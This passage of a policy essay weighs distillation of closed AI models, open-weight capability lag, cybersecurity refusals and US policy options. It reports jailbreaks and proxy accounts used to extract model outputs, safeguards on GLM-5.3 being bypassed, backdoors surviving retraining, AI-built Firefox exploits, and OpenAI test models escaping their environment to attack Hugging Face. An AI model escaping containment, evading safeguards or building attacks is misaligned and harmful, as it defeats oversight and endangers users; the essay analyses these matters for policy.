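With $g = 10$, a threefold saving corresponds to 5.7 months and a 1.3-fold saving to 1.4 months. The tenfold growth is an assumption, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives reason to doubt any constant rate, so the table also includes a slower and a faster rate.

| Saving lost ($k$) | Added lag if $g = 5$ | Added lag if $g = 10$ | Added lag if $g = 30$ |
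|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0.7 months | 0.5 months | 0.3 months |
| 1.3 times | 2.0 months | 1.4 months | 0.9 months |
| 2 times | 5.2 months | 3.6 months | 2.4 months |
| 3 times | 8.2 months | 5.7 months | 3.9 months |

When closed models improve faster, open-weight models are fewer months behind, but the difference in ability stays the same because closed models gain more each month.

The larger values of $k$, like Epoch's several-fold estimate, apply to a developer that loses all distillation. Hiding reasoning removes only part of that. If distillation from every source saved a factor of four, and answers, summaries and open-weight teachers could still save a factor of three, the loss would be a factor of $4/3$, which adds 1.5 months when $g = 10$.

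Nobody knows how much compute the remaining sources save. Anthropic's and OpenAI's experiments with summaries and full traces measured differences in scores, which don't convert directly into compute. Either company could measure how much extra RL the student model trained on summaries needs to match the one trained on full traces.

The calculation also assumes that distillation acts like extra computing in every field, although Epoch's estimates of the saving vary widely by benchmark. It assumes that the developer loses access completely, keeps nothing from earlier campaigns, and doesn't respond by inventing better methods, buying practice tasks or moving researchers onto RL. A developer that responded in any of these ways would lose less time than the table shows.

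The current lag provides a rough check on $k$. With $g = 10$, a company with a tenth of its rivals' computing should be 12 months behind if it were equally efficient. If it is only four months behind, then better methods, copied ideas and distillation together make its computing about 4.6 times as effective. Distillation alone could contribute a larger factor only if the company did worse than its rivals in other ways. In Epoch's model data, for example, Kimi K2.5 came within two ECI points of GPT-5 almost six months later, with less than a tenth of GPT-5's estimated training compute. But Epoch labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative, and later developers benefit from general progress in methods whether or not they distil.

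### Whether the lag has grown since August

Anthropic and OpenAI introduced their stronger defences between August and November 2026. The lag at release fell from 95 days for Kimi K3, whose weights came out just before this period, to 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out near the end of it. This drop is only very weak evidence against the defences' effectiveness.

Developers need months to turn collected text into a finished model. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights nine weeks after Anthropic's limits on reusing reasoning took effect for new accounts, so it could have collected any closed-model text it used before then. OpenAI introduced its updated defences only in November, with GPT-6.2 Astra.

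The lag also can't have grown much yet. If open-weight models had stopped improving altogether on 31 August, it would have grown by 94 days by 3 December. Even if losing distillation eventually adds 5.7 months, only about half of that could have appeared so far.

Single releases are too noisy to reveal a smaller effect. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on Raschka's index, which put it 64 days behind. If it had scored 323, as Ergo did, it would have been 148 days behind on the same date. Those 14 points, about 4 per cent of its score, would have added almost three months. Moonshot might gain or lose that many points for reasons unrelated to distillation, so an added lag of 1.4 months would be impossible to detect in one release and hard to detect in five.

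Lags are also hard to compare over time because Artificial Analysis replaces the tests in its Intelligence Index as models improve. The June estimate for GLM-5.2 used version 4.1, while the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which has nine component tests. A difference between a June lag from the old version and a December lag from the new one might reflect the change of tests. Raschka chose the company's Progress Index because it keeps a common scale over time.

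The 84-day gap between Amazon's Ergo and Moonshot's model on 3 December can't be treated as the value of unauthorized distillation. Amazon is an American company that would be expected to obey closed providers' terms, while the US government accuses Moonshot of breaking them. But the two companies may also differ in skill, spending and priorities, and the scores don't show how either trained its model.

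### Results that would favour each view

Changes in lag over time would be more informative than a single comparison between companies. Suppose that, by late 2027, the accused Chinese developers' lag has grown from three months to six and Amazon's from six to seven. Faster progress in the leading closed models would affect everyone and could explain one month of the Chinese developers' increase. The other two months would come from things that affected only the Chinese developers. These include the defences, but also a November 2026 US rule on their use of advanced chips abroad.

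Even this comparison could understate the effect of withholding if Amazon or other American developers train on Chinese open-weight models. A shortage of good traces would then affect them too, perhaps half a year later.

The strongest evidence for the providers' case would be a longer lag for models whose developers collected their data under the new defences, probably those released from spring 2027 onwards. If traces matter as much as OpenAI's experiments suggest, the lag should lengthen most on long tasks and in offensive security. It should also shorten again if someone finds a way around the defences. A lag that lengthened on all kinds of task at once would be weaker evidence, because closed laboratories may pull ahead for other reasons. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could run RL directly on feedback from their users, which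 open-weight developers with fewer customers would find hard to match.

Lambert's view that open-weight developers can manage without closed models' reasoning would gain support if the lag stayed about the same through 2027 while extraction remained rare. Researchers would have to measure the lag on private tests such as PortBench or long ones such as AISI's simulated attacks, because developers could keep up on familiar public benchmarks by training for them. Researchers would also have to check that extraction had remained rare, because if developers had distilled closed models undetected, a steady lag would show only that the defences had failed.

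Some critics think withholding mainly harms people who obey the rules. For their argument, the gap between Chinese and American open-weight models matters more than the gap between open-weight and closed models. Their case would be stronger if Chinese developers kept their three-month lead over Amazon and there were good evidence that closed models' outputs had helped them keep it. If American developers caught up without permission to train on those outputs, the ban on doing so would seem much less harmful. Neither result would show how much hidden reasoning harms customers and researchers, whose complaints don't depend on which open-weight model is ahead.

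## Answers and whole models held back for safety

Closed providers hide reasoning partly to protect their commercial lead. They say they refuse detailed answers about hacking or biological weapons, and offer some models only to chosen customers, because the help could do serious harm. Open-weight developers who would have trained on the withheld answers lose that source of training data. But customers who are refused an answer, or can't get approved for a restricted model, may turn to an open-weight one.

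### What providers refuse

Anthropic uses automated systems to check requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work, and can shut down accounts, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). OpenAI describes a similar system for cybersecurity in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). It trains its models to refuse requests that would clearly enable abuse and monitors use across its products. When a request looks unsafe, OpenAI may block the output or send the request to a less capable model.

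Rerouting gives the customer an answer, but a worse one. TechRadar reports that Claude Fable 5 passes cybersecurity questions to an older model. Anyone training a model on Fable 5's answers to those questions would then be training it on the older model's answers.

Deciding which answers to withhold is hard because attackers and defenders need the same knowledge. An engineer protecting a payment system has to know how someone might break into it. OpenAI concedes that no system can fully prevent misuse "without severely impacting defensive uses". In December 2025 it therefore planned a trusted access programme that would give approved customers working on defence tiered access to stronger abilities. It had not yet decided which abilities to offer widely and which to restrict.

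OpenAI had reason to hurry because its models' score on capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into a practice system, had risen from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 76 per cent in November.

Refusals in biology raise the same difficulty, since a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack can ask the same question about a virus. But findings about software may not apply to biology. AISI says its hacking tests don't support conclusions about other abilities, and a head start of a few months might be enough time to repair a browser but far too little to develop a vaccine.

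### Claude Mythos and the head start

In April 2026 Anthropic went further and withheld a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale. Anthropic described it as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. Only trusted defenders could use it, through Anthropic's Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a later account from Anthropic, says the project found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model.

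Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was one of those defenders. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mythos Preview helped Mozilla find and fix 271 bugs in one version of Firefox, and that Mozilla rated 180 of them highly serious. In 2025, Mozilla typically fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* also credits big improvements in Mozilla's own methods for directing models and filtering out false alarms.

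A restriction covers only the company that adopts it. O'Reilly's *Radar Trends to Watch* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's decision with OpenAI's decision to make GPT-5.5 generally available that spring. AISI found that both companies' models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen since it began testing. OpenAI could still refuse requests and ban accounts, so the two companies relied on different safeguards for similar abilities.

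The head start ended within five months. Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 in August but delayed publishing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to the full title of *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Fasano and colleagues judge that this model, too, is strong at building complete attacks by itself. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time but never worked on Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but CAISI also ranked GLM-5.3 as the open-weight model with the strongest cyber abilities in an assessment published in September.

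### How much the lost teacher mattered

Zhipu couldn't have bought answers from Mythos Preview as an ordinary customer, but it quickly came close to the model's abilities, partly by training on practice tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Zhipu needed more training environments than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build them. A separate agent checked that each task was solvable and then graded GLM-5.3's attempts. Zhipu counted a grader's verdict only if, in testing, the grader accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one.

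None of this required text from Mythos. Other closed models, such as Claude or GPT, could still have helped by building the tasks. The security company Graphistry suggested in June that the previous model, GLM-5.2, might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) treats this as unproven, and Zhipu did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

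A provider that refuses every offensive question withholds the most direct lessons in attacking, but a distiller can still learn the underlying skills from the model's defensive answers. In OpenAI's experiment, student models that learned from a teacher's defensive work also became better at attacking.

Interconnected expects limited releases of models such as Mythos and Fable to change little, because many Chinese laboratories don't need distillation. AISI found that open-weight models' lag in cybersecurity is narrowing, which gives this view some support. But AISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed models from before Mythos, so its result is weak evidence of what restricting Mythos achieved. Barry estimates that open-weight models trail further in cybersecurity than overall. Losing access to stronger models for distillation could account for some of that difference, or cybersecurity may be harder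 to catch up in.

### Customers who turn to open-weight models

Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and datasets, is the clearest example of demand moving toward open-weight models. In July 2026 it discovered that an AI agent had broken into its systems and left a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyse the log with leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands.

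Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours work that it says would usually take days. Running the model there also kept the attacker's data, including the passwords and keys in it, inside the company. Hugging Face now advises defenders to have a capable model ready before an incident, but adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

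The attackers were two of OpenAI's models. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, says OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model with reduced refusals when they escaped from the test environment. The institute expects the delay caused by refusals to be the first part of the incident that security chiefs recognise. A trusted access programme could have prevented that delay, but only if Hugging Face had joined before the attack and been approved for this kind of work.

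David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, publicised a claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to. This example is much weaker, because SiliconANGLE (2026) traces the claim to one developer who had used the model.

Neither case shows how many customers have switched. Rising use of open-weight models wouldn't show it either, because customers have other reasons to prefer them, including price. For hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI puts the average cost at $15.17 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2, at the developers' advertised prices. A company might switch to GLM-5.2 to save about 60 per cent without ever having had a request refused. Closed providers could measure the effect of refusals directly by checking whether customers buy less in the months after a refusal than similar customers who had no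 requests refused.

The open-weight developer may also gain less from a switch than the closed provider loses. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 itself, so Zhipu received no API fees and no record of how the model performed. Zhipu gained a good reputation with security teams, which could bring paying customers later but doesn't replace training data from a stronger model.

### Marginal risk

People who argue about open-weight releases often use the idea of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. If $R_{\text{before}}$ is the expected harm without the release and $R_{\text{after}}$ is the expected harm with it, then

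$$\text{marginal risk} = R_{\text{after}} - R_{\text{before}}$$

A hypothetical group of criminals can't write its own attack software. With only their own skills and an occasional trick that gets past a closed model's refusals, they carry out 12 serious attacks a year. They would carry out 26 if closed models answered them freely and 30 if they had a capable open-weight model. The difference is that closed providers would still ban some of their accounts, while nobody can ban them from using an open-weight model. A developer then publishes a capable open-weight model.

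| Situation before the release | Attacks a year before | Attacks a year after | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models answer freely, and no open model can answer | 26 | 30 | 4 |
| Closed models refuse, and no open model can answer | 12 | 30 | 18 |
| Closed models refuse, but an open model already can answer | 30 | 30 | 0 |

When closed providers start refusing, the marginal risk of the first capable open release rises from 4 attacks a year to 18. The release itself is no more dangerous, since criminals carry out 30 attacks a year after it either way. The increase comes from the 14 attacks a year that the refusals had prevented and the release makes possible again. A second open model of the same ability adds no attacks, whether closed models refuse or not.

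The refusals were still worthwhile. They prevent seven attacks if six months pass before the open release. Defenders can also use that time to repair software. If the repairs stop a third of all attacks, the criminals manage 8 attacks a year before the release and 20 after it, so the release's marginal risk falls from 18 to 12 attacks a year.

The zero in the last row depends on the second model being no better than the first. In practice, each new model tends to be somewhat better, and the small increases add up. If ten releases each add two attacks a year, each looks harmless compared with its predecessor, but together they add 20 attacks a year. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that Moonshot's model is the first open-weight model to reach Claude Mythos 5's level on AISI's new simulated networks. Its marginal risk is the amount by which it exceeds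 GLM-5.3 and other open models, regardless of how closely it matches Claude.

Sacks sees "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". He is largely right about those tasks, since, as in this example, refusing requests that GLM-5.3 answers mostly inconveniences people like Hugging Face's staff. But closed models can still do things in cybersecurity that no open model can, and refusing those requests still denies attackers help they can't get elsewhere. A provider could reasonably relax its filters as open models improve while keeping its newest abilities restricted.

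### What Epoch found with GLM-5.3

A published software fix can reveal the flaw it repairs, so anyone who understands it quickly has a chance to attack people who haven't yet received the update. Epoch AI tested what an attacker could do with GLM-5.3 in the days before the update arrives. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report that the model produced working attacks on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Someone using one of those versions only had to visit a web page for the attacker to be able to read files on their computer.

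Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took no more than 48 hours. None of the companies hosting the model, including Zhipu, refused the work, although Epoch had presented it as a security exercise. Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed after Epoch spent about $100,000 on them. Ament and colleagues warn that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

The 1,000 dollars doesn't include preparation. Epoch spent more than 100,000 dollars on Firefox in total, including early tests and a realistic environment to run them in. That is about 17,000 dollars for each of the six versions. A criminal group might have to make a similar initial investment, but wouldn't have to repeat it for every new version.

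Closed models could already do this kind of work. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview built eight working attacks from 18 recent Firefox fixes, and that Anthropic's public models could build some with their safeguards off. Few attackers had access to Mythos Preview or to the public models without safeguards, so before GLM-5.3 most attackers were close to the situation in the middle row of the table. Epoch's six successes measure what GLM-5.3 can do, but to estimate its marginal risk, researchers would have to run the same test with GLM-5.2 and with Claude behind its usual safeguards. If GLM-5.2 broke into five of the six versions, GLM-5.3 would have added very little risk.

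### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Supporters of open release say that defenders gain more because they can share what they learn. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. In his letter *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng uses the Hugging Face incident to argue that open models make defence easier. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Zhipu claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity.

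The incident is good evidence that refusals can hurt defenders in an emergency. It is weaker evidence about whether refusals do more harm than good overall, because it involves one well-equipped company using one open model after a break-in. Ng describes a choice between open models and overcautious closed ones, but giving verified defenders better access to closed models would address much of his complaint.

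Opponents argue that attackers move faster than defenders. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI, also quoted by The Next Web, says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do. Figures in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) support him. The security firm Dream watched one attacker build a working attack nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed. Companies took a median of 43 days to repair critical flaws in 2025, up from 32 the year before. The nine-hour figure comes from a single case, but even Epoch's 48-hour limit is a small fraction of the 43-day median.

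There is less evidence that open-weight models have caused much harm. Dream also found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, but an open-source agent can run on a closed model. In early autumn Lambert wrote that GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month with little visible effect. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. By contrast, the podcaster Rob Wiblin had predicted "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained the model.

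Then came a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that some called Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it. He argues that finding a flaw is only one step towards harm. An attacker using Epoch's Firefox attack, for instance, would still have to get people to visit the page. Disclosures are also an ambiguous sign, since a defender may have found the flaw first.

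Lambert's conclusion about April doesn't follow from what happened in September. By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, defenders had spent months using Mythos to find flaws, and Mozilla alone had fixed hundreds. The restriction Lambert thought unnecessary may have partly caused the calm he observed. The fixes also created a risk, because attackers can learn where to look from every published fix, and Epoch's experiment shows that an open-weight model can now use that information before users are safe.

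Some security specialists think the debate over access already matters much less. Uren (2026) wrote in June that progress in open-weight models had made the debate about Mythos moot. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects attackers to use open-weight models to find unknown flaws and to run long frauds with little human supervision. Saxe wants the discussion to move beyond denying attackers access. Ament and colleagues suggest steps for software makers, such as keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and sending them to users sooner. Firefox and Chrome now issue updates every week, but Epoch thinks that may still be too slow.

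## What follows for open-weight release policy and competition

American policy on distillation so far consists of a White House memorandum, a bill that had not become law by mid-November 2026, and a rule on renting advanced chips that applies to Chinese companies whether or not they distil. None of these bans open-weight models. Some people in Washington want to go further, and others want the government to stay out. Much of their disagreement is about facts that nobody has established.

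### The law in December 2026

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4) on 23 April 2026. In it, the president's chief science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities based mainly in China of "exploiting American expertise and innovation", as AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reports. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, he said they used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) and networks of proxy accounts.

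The US government promised to help American developers detect extraction, encourage them to share information, and work out with them how to hold offenders to account, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026). It did not specify penalties. In *AI Distillation Attacks*, IAPS, an AI policy think tank, calls for specific penalties and for measures that address distillation and access to chips together.

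Sharing information matters because no company sees a whole distillation campaign. A distiller can query GPT-5.5 through OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon at the same time, and CNAS points out that each would see only part of the traffic. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the requests go to Amazon, which promises not to share customers' text with the model's developer. Incentives also differ, because Anthropic loses if a rival copies Claude, while a cloud company can sell both models. The big American cloud companies already host models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot.

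A presidential security memorandum in June also relied on voluntary cooperation. It directed defence and intelligence officials to work with "willing private-sector companies" to protect frontier models from theft and copying (The Next Web, *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*).

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283; US House of Representatives, 2026) would add penalties. Its stated purpose is to prevent foreign adversaries from extracting "key technical features" of closed American models. Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced it on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously a week later.

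FDD Action's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), an advocacy group's endorsement of the bill, explains how it would work. The secretary of state would assess which foreign entities of concern are extracting the capabilities of closed American models, and those entities would go on a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". The government could then add them to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to them, or impose blocking sanctions, which freeze their assets and forbid Americans to do business with them.

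In June, Huizenga proposed adding the text of H.R. 8283 to a larger bill (US House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). H.R. 8283 was still not law on 15 November, when Hansen urged the government to pass it (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). A milder bipartisan bill from October would have the US standards agency, NIST, help companies counter distillation (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

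The chip rule is already in force. Before it, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already required licences for advanced chips going to Chinese-headquartered companies, even outside China, as BIS (2026) reminded exporters in May. But a Chinese company could still rent chips that somebody else owned, for example in a Malaysian data centre. Since 19 November, data centres have needed a licence if they use advanced American chips to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. BIS (2026) says the purpose is to stop companies from using remote computing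 to get around existing export limits.

The rule treats a Chinese company that has never used Claude the same as one that ran thousands of fraudulent accounts. It may slow both, but it gives neither a reason to avoid distilling. It could also weaken H.R. 8283's threat of placement on the Entity List, because a company that has already lost access to American chips has less to lose from being listed.

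### Reported delays at Moonshot and Zhipu

A week after the rule took effect, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) described the rule's likely effects, citing unnamed people familiar with the companies. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to become a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, but hadn't done so. One person blamed the delay partly on providers' improved defences against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the release into early 2027 or later.

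This is more direct evidence that the defences slow open-weight developers than the benchmark scores so far. But it comes from one anonymous person, who said the defences were only part of the cause, and large training runs often finish late for other reasons. Zhipu also kept releasing models. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which has a quarter of the parameters planned for GLM-5.5. Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform like a model with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

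Moonshot's forecast concerns chips and not distillation, and it would affect the capability lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose a developer's model trails by $L$ months on the day of its release, and the next one arrives $I$ months later. Because the lag keeps growing until the next release, the average over the cycle is

$$\text{average lag} = L + \frac{I}{2}$$

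With $L = 3$, the average lag is six months if the interval is six months, and nine months if the interval is a year. The best available open-weight model might not be this far behind, because Zhipu, DeepSeek or an American developer could release a better one in the meantime. Such releases would reduce the lag less if the rule slowed all the Chinese developers at once.

### Six policies and the facts they depend on

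| Policy | How it would work | Fact in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Punish unauthorized extraction | Sanctions on companies that collect outputs by fraud | Whether investigators can prove who did it, and how much it helped |
| Leave matters alone | Terms of use and technical defences, with no new law | Whether providers can stop most extraction by themselves |
| Restrict foreign open models | Limits on Chinese models in American systems | Whether these models carry dangers that similar American ones don't |
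| Test open and closed models to one standard | Safety tests before release | How much risk a new open model adds to those already available |
| Delay open releases | API access first, weights some months later | Whether defenders could use the time before a similar model appeared |
| License distillation | Closed providers sell training rights to vetted domestic developers | How much a closed teacher adds to open ones |

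A government could combine several of these options. For instance, it could punish fraud while helping American developers distil lawfully. It would be harder to restrict Chinese models while leaving American developers free to learn from them.

### Punishing extraction, or leaving it to the providers

Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wants the United States to sanction Chinese laboratories for "industrial-scale fraud" without restricting distillation itself. He argues that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable, because any customer can rearrange a model's answers into training data. If providers could make their models impossible to distil, he says, this would protect two or three companies at the expense of every other developer. He thinks Washington already has the legal powers it needs. Hansen also wants Entity List sanctions, to give the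 United States more time to develop its models safely.

Fedasiuk expects enforcement to slow Chinese progress but not stop it. He credits DeepSeek-R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and says Moonshot independently developed its methods for running many agents together. If he is right, sanctions might be a fair punishment for fraud but do little for America's lead.

H.R. 8283 draws the line less carefully than Fedasiuk does, according to critics cited in a Taiwanese news report, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026). They say its definition of extraction relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service. These are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time, so a provider could in effect widen a federal offence by changing its terms. A Chinese student who published a few thousand of Claude's answers for a safety study might break the same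 terms as a company that collected millions. The critics want the definition to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and they want explicit protection for open-source development and safety research.

The critics also object that a public list of attackers could end up being based on AI companies' accusations. They want Congress to require a public summary of the evidence for each name. This seems a modest demand, given how little of their evidence Anthropic and OpenAI have published. But a summary detailed enough to convince outsiders might also show distillers how the providers caught them.

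The accusations against Moonshot show why the kind of proof matters. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, and threatened sanctions. The next day Kratsios said Moonshot had built a sophisticated platform to copy Claude Fable without detection. A watermark here would be a statistical pattern in one model's text that another model can pick up when trained on it. Finding one would show that a model had learned from American text, but not how its developer got the text. Kimi K3 could have absorbed the pattern from another open-weight model or from public web pages. Evidence that Moonshot used fraudulent accounts would be much stronger. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, also calls the question of who owns the data in AI systems "fraught", so a case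 built on fraudulent accounts would be stronger than one built on ownership.

Lambert wants the industry to "choose their battles". In Interconnects, he argues that fully restricting distillation seems almost impossible, because distillers can spread their requests across so many routes, and that limiting chip sales would have far more effect. Some software engineers who use Chinese models go further and say nothing improper has happened to American intellectual property.

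If governments did nothing, providers could still defend themselves, and they appear to be getting better at it. If Anthropic's estimate of a 90 to 99 per cent fall in extracted reasoning is right, there is less extraction left for a new law to deter. But a provider can only see traffic on its own servers, and it can't force a cloud company to investigate customers. CNAS argues that policymakers can't wait for complete information. That is a good argument for easy steps such as sharing signs of attack, but a weaker one for sanctions, which are hard to reverse and could make American companies afraid to use a developer's models even when the weights are free to download.

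### Restricting Chinese models

Fedasiuk describes a camp in Washington that wants to limit Chinese AI models in American infrastructure or ban them outright. Its members cite security risks and intellectual property theft. A ban could cover only federal agencies and their contractors, or it could also stop American cloud companies from hosting the models.

Sequoia Capital doesn't allege that any Chinese model has a backdoor, but says research has shown that backdoors can survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training meant to remove them. A company that retrains Qwen therefore can't be sure that retraining would remove a backdoor. Sequoia thinks many consumer apps could accept that risk, but that defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure could not. This suggests restricting Chinese models only in sensitive uses, since a backdoor in a model that controls an electricity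 network could do far more damage than one in a shopping assistant.

A general ban would hurt American companies and researchers much more. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that beat American ones on price, though Nvidia would sell fewer chips if they stopped. Researchers would lose some of the best open-weight models to study. On 3 December the best American open-weight model was 84 days further behind the frontier than the best Chinese one, so many users would have to accept a weaker model or pay for a closed one.

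It is unclear how many people use Chinese open-source models. Fedasiuk says these models now account for most of the world's AI workloads. Epoch AI warns against drawing a similar conclusion from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, where Chinese models are among the most popular. Most people who use Claude don't go through OpenRouter, so its figures make Chinese models look more dominant than they are.

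A ban would also do little to stop criminals, who could keep using copies they had already downloaded. It is therefore easier to justify as protection against hidden flaws in Chinese models than as a way to keep dangerous abilities from attackers.

### One standard for open and closed models, and the charge of regulatory capture

In July 2026, rivals OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that developers lose control of a model once its weights are public. Supporters of open models see this as an advantage, since no single company can decide who uses them. David Sacks and other critics saw a danger of regulatory capture, in which the largest companies obtain safety rules that entrench them by making it harder for competitors to release models.

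According to Axios, OpenAI's spokesperson said progress in Chinese open-weight models was "not an argument against openness". The company wanted a national framework that would let the government evaluate new models quickly, but it hadn't explained how open models would fit into it. Bessent said the administration would hold Chinese models to the same standards as American ones, but there were no detailed American standards to apply at the time. In the Washington Post, the investor Bill Gurley objected to licensing open models as though they were a danger, which he thought went against the free-market principles behind American innovation.

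Closed providers have an interest in the outcome, which is a reason to examine their proposals, but that doesn't make Amodei wrong about what happens after weights become public. Regulatory capture is better judged by what a rule would require, and of whom. Requiring every developer to be able to withdraw its model would ban open weights by definition. The government could require independent testing without banning them, though the cost would matter. If a test cost $2 million, it would be a minor expense for OpenAI but a fifth of the budget of a start-up with $10 million. The government could reduce this problem by paying for the tests, or by requiring them only for models above a certain level of ability.

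The two companies' positions on a Massachusetts bill suggest how much regulation each would accept. Anthropic endorsed a version that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and would let the state's attorney general sue developers who didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a later version without these requirements. The version Anthropic endorsed would have imposed real costs on Anthropic too, which is evidence that it wasn't simply trying to burden others, but a smaller open-weight developer might have found those costs harder to bear.

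It is hard to decide what counts as holding open-weight and closed models to the same standard. If the government tests each model as its developer supplies it, an open-weight model might pass by refusing every dangerous request, although anyone could later train the refusals away. If the government removes the safeguards from both kinds of model before testing, a closed model could fail even though no customer can use it in that state. The government would learn more by measuring what a determined user could get each model to do, through the API for a closed model and after further training for an open one.

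Such a test would be stricter on an open-weight model than on a closed one of equal ability, because users can do more with open weights. The people setting the standard would also need to estimate marginal risk, to avoid blocking models that add little to what attackers can already download. They would also have limited power over foreign developers. The Treasury could keep a Chinese model off American clouds, but it couldn't stop Moonshot from publishing the weights in China.

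### Delaying the weights

Zhipu delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the cybersecurity risk, and Meta was reportedly planning in April to offer open versions of its next models "eventually". A regulator could require such a delay for models above some level of ability. The developer would first sell access through an API, where it could filter requests and ban accounts, and then publish the weights after defenders had had time to prepare.

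The delay helps only until another developer releases a similar model. If one company waits three months but a competitor publishes an equally capable model after one, defenders gain one month. Companies took a median of 43 days to fix critical flaws in 2025, so one month would be too short for most of them, while three months could help considerably. A delay therefore works best when all the leading open-weight developers observe it, which would require cooperation between the United States and China.

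Delaying a release also hurts some of the people the delay is meant to protect. During an intrusion, Hugging Face's staff needed a model they could run on their own machines, and an older one might have worked less well. Early access for vetted defenders and researchers would help, but the developer would have to trust them not to leak the weights.

A developer also has a commercial reason to delay releasing a model's weights. While the model is available only through an API, the developer can hide the reasoning, charge for every request and build a lead over rivals who would train on the full traces. Outsiders may therefore find it hard to tell whether a company is delaying for safety or for profit, but defenders would benefit equally from the extra time.

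### Licensing distillation to American developers

Sequoia Capital and Garry Tan want American developers to be able to distil lawfully from the best American models. Under Sequoia's plan, a company that bought training rights from a closed provider could publish the resulting model or keep it private. Each licence would cover specified abilities, and the provider would meter and audit its use.

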